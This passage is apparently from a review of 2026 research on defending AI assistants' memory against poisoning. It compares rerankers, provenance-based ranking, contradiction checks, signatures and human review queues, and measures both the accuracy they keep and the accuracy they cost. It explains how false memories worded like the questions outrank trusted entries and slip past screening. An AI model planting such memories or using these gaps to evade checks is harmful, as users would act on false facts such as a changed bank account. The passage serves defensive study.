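| Reranker | +0.6 points | −2.6 to +3.8 | 3.0% | 169 of 7,650 memories |
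| All four | +4.7 points | +0.1 to +9.4 | 4.5% | 9 turns, 101 memories |

No defence caused a measurable loss of correct answers. The apparent gains aren't benefits of the defences, because blocking one turn changes the memories the software extracts afterwards, and rebuilding a store can shift the results by itself. On one conversation, accuracy moved by nine points even though the provenance check blocked nothing.

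The provenance result is weak evidence about provenance checks because LoCoMo doesn't record where its turns came from. The software therefore treated every turn as the user's, and the check had nothing to block.

The reranker dropped at least one memory for 14.9% of the questions. An annotator who didn't know the outcomes reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided four unclear cases. They found good grounds for dropping only two. Another 26 were relevant to the question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases, usually because the other retrieved memories were enough. If an assistant has stored a supplier's account number only once, no other memory can supply it when that one is dropped.

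Bhowmik thinks the reranker makes mistakes because it judges a short extract without the question or the original turn. The reranker can also repeat a mistake whenever the software retrieves the same memory. On average, it dropped each rejected memory 2.4 times.

An earlier version of the study reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but it compared reranker answers from GPT-4o-mini with baseline answers from Gemini. Changing the model without any defence accounted for 2.9 of those points, and the remaining 1.5 could be chance. The corrected intervals are still consistent with losses of a point or two, and the results cover only one model and one memory system. Losses can be far larger elsewhere. Bhowmik cites a prompt-injection detector in the AgentDojo benchmark whose false alarms cut the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

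### How much of a poisoned memory still works

*Utility Under Attack*, an August 2026 paper, measures how many questions an assistant can still answer when its memory already contains poison. Its author, Arulnidhi Karunanidhi of Quantify Labs, tested Aegis, the memory system he builds.

The test used 120 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the evidence for each question is hidden among about 50 chat sessions. For each question, an LLM wrote three short exchanges containing a false answer, such as that the user has 15 Spotify playlists instead of 20. These 360 poisoned memories made up 1.2% of the store. They contained no instructions, and nobody refined them to get past the defences.

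Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, which is 35% of its original level. Aegis screens the content of every write and refused none of the 360.

The screening does work on prompt injection, but less well than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract combines a detection rate of 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5% on harmless sentences that contain suspicious words, but these figures come from two different configurations. With its LLM stage, Aegis caught 83.2% of indirect injections and flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences. Without that stage, it caught 62.0% and flagged 1.5%. Claude Haiku 4.5, used alone as a judge, caught more than either configuration, at 93.2%, and flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences. Two detectors built on an older kind of language model flagged 42.8% of them.

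### Ranking by provenance

Since screening missed the poison, the defence depended on retrieval. Aegis ranks each memory by a weighted sum:

score = wₛ · similarity + wₜ · trust + smaller terms

Memories from the user's own conversations have a trust score of 0.7, and those from untrusted channels have a score of 0. Other things being equal, an untrusted memory therefore ranks above one from the user's conversations if its similarity score is higher by more than 0.7 · wₜ ÷ wₛ, where wₜ and wₛ are the weights on trust and similarity. The poison repeated the wording of the questions, which raised its similarity score 0.32 above that of the trusted memory.

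| Poisoned store | wₜ, wₛ | Lead needed | Accuracy | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No provenance ranking | – | – | 30.0% | 35% |
| Default setting | 0.15, 0.60 | 0.175 | 31.7% | 37% |
| Raised setting | 0.35, 0.45 | 0.544 | 47.5% | 56% |

The default setting had no detectable effect. The raised setting helped, but every untrusted memory in this test was poisoned, so the label perfectly predicted poisoning. Karunanidhi then built two more stores to separate "untrusted" from "false".

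In the first, 18.7% of the memories were honest but untrusted. The raised setting increased accuracy from 31.7% to 70.0%. However, none of those honest memories contained an answer, so excluding them removed only irrelevant material.

In the second test, there was no poison, and the memories that contained the answers had arrived through untrusted channels. Accuracy fell from 85.8% (103 correct answers) to 4.2% (5). The software retrieved none of the evidence for any question, and the assistant usually said it didn't know.

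The raised setting excluded the honest memories from untrusted sources, but in the original store poison still filled 8.8% of the retrieved places, about 1.3 of 15. The paper's conclusion that the setting excludes untrusted content outright is therefore true only of the honest memories. An attacker can sometimes overcome the penalty by copying the wording of a question, but an honest source has no reason to do this and is shut out. If a supplier emails its genuine new account number, the employee's old entry with 4471 would probably outrank the email.

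Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many retrieved places untrusted memories can fill, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't built this. The cap would have to be low, because without a defence, poison filled only three of the 15 places and still cut the memory's usefulness by two-thirds. Within the cap, poison worded like the question would also tend to outrank legitimate untrusted memories.

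### What an attack success rate leaves out

The paper argues that attack success rate is the wrong main measure for memory security. Poison can push the true evidence out of the context without leading the assistant to the false answer. The attack then counts as a failure, although the assistant can no longer answer. The rate also doesn't count losses that occur without an attack, such as the 98 correct answers lost in the store without poison.

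Other studies reveal such losses in different ways. *MemoryDojo* scores current tasks separately from recall of earlier conversations. Poisoning left the task scores largely intact but reduced recall in three memory systems. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) reports the loss a defence causes for each combination of abilities that a task needs. An average over all tasks would hide, for example, that blocking outgoing email doesn't affect a user who only wants the assistant to remember things.

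### Where the two studies overlap

Both studies ran pattern-based screening on ordinary conversation and found few false alarms. Bhowmik's patterns blocked none of 2,250 turns. Aegis refused 109 of 124,462 exchanges (0.09%) because they contained text that looked like a password. But Aegis also accepted 360 poisoned memories, which shows that screening raises few false alarms partly because it does not flag plain statements, whether true or false.

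Provenance defences lost no answers in Bhowmik's study because its conversations contained no untrusted turns. They lost nearly every answer in part of Karunanidhi's study, where all the evidence was untrusted. A working assistant would fall somewhere between the two. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be roughly proportional, so if a tenth of the evidence is untrusted, about a tenth of the answers would be lost. Nous had a similar problem, with accuracy on genuine corrections from low-trust sources falling to 54%.

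A detector that infers misuse from an agent's sequence of operations can also raise false alarms in ordinary use. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested one on ordinary work with 13 models, and it wrongly flagged 41.2% of sessions. An agent that recalls a deadline and emails its team performs the same operations as one that leaks a secret. The first version of the study had measured false alarms only in sessions that contained poison.

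### Contradiction checks and signatures

Neither *The Price of Safety* nor *Utility Under Attack* tested a contradiction check or a signature. Bhowmik's reranker judged each memory separately, and both studies used unverified labels to identify where entries came from.

In *Accept Changes, Reject Attacks*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much A-MemGuard's consistency check, a comparison made at retrieval, degrades ordinary use. They count an answer only if it is correct and the selected memories include all the evidence it needs, up to date and free of attacks. This stricter count matters because one memory system answered 66.0% of poisoned questions correctly but scored 0.0% on this measure.

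With a small Qwen model managing the memory, A-MemGuard raised the score on a set of only 47 poisoned questions from 5.0% to 21.3%. On 866 ordinary questions, the score fell from 40.6% to 33.3% because the check also discarded valid memories. On a separate benchmark, AgentPoison, A-MemGuard lowered the score even under attack, from 64.0% to 44.0%. Zhao and colleagues got better results by training the model on examples of genuine changes and attacks, but poisoned memories still reached the selection for 59.6% of the attacked questions.

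In *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*, Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026) tested a write-time gate in a memory shared by several debating agents. The gate lowers a proposed fact's score if the fact contradicts a stored one. As first designed, it rejected none of 122 poisoned facts, and after three repairs it rejected three. It also marked 123 stored facts as superseded, including true ones. Answer quality fell by 0.075 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Every question in that run was under attack, so this figure doesn't show how much the gate lowers answer quality in ordinary use.

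Giving the agents all the conflicting facts, labelled with writer and trust score, worked much better than letting the software choose one. F1 rose from 0.116 to 0.456, and successful attacks fell from 22 to 7 out of 122. When the search was limited to 40 candidate facts per question instead of 200, it missed most of the planted contradictions, and F1 rose by only 0.043 overall.

Signature checks have caused almost no disruption to ordinary use in the few tests available. SMSR's agent answered 90% of clean questions correctly with or without tags, and MemLineage refused no legitimate actions in Ouyang and Hou's scripted tasks, which were based on trusted entries. Those entries all had valid signatures, so the tests don't cover a colleague who has lost her key or a supplier who never had one.

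### A queue of 209 entries

Many designs hold doubtful entries and ask a person about them. Suppose an assistant writes 10,000 entries to memory, 10 of them poisoned. A gate catches 90% of the poisoned entries and wrongly holds 2% of the honest ones, close to the reranker's 2.2%.

- Poisoned entries held: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- Honest entries held: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200
- Poisoned share of the queue: 9 ÷ 209 ≈ 4%

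The reviewer sees about 22 honest entries for each poisoned one. Better detection would hardly help, since catching all ten poisoned entries would raise their share of the queue only to about 5%. For half the queue to be poison, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%. Axelsson (1999) described the same problem in intrusion detection systems and concluded that they might need a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000. When poison is rare, most of the entries that even an honest reviewer rejects are harmless. Jiang and colleagues allow for this in PerMIT, where penalties for wrongful rejections depend on how many entries a person has inspected.

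A gate can score well on common measures even when this queue is long. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) defines admission precision as the share of stored entries that are correct, and admission recall as the share of correct candidates that the gate stores. If every honest entry counts as correct, the gate in the example has 99.99% precision and 98% recall.

People don't review such queues well. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding assistant's permission requests. The company hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped it. About 17% did so when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

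If the reviewer in the example did as well as the average tester, she would stop about one of the nine poisoned entries and approve the other eight. Nine of the ten would then end up in memory, including the one the gate missed, although the gate had caught 90%. The comparison is rough because Anthropic published the study in support of its automatic alternative, and because the testers were judging commands in an unfamiliar project, whereas an accounts clerk may know very well that a supplier hasn't changed banks.

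Checking fewer kinds of entry can raise the share of poison in the review queue. Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 writes concern bank details, including all ten poisoned ones, and the gate checks only those. At the same error rates, it holds nine poisoned entries and about two honest ones. But genuine changes of bank look more like attacks than most entries do. If the gate held half of the 90 honest entries, the queue would contain 45 honest entries and nine poisoned ones, so 17% would be poisoned. That is still four times the share in the original queue, with 54 entries to review instead of 209. However, nobody would review poisoned entries on any other subject.
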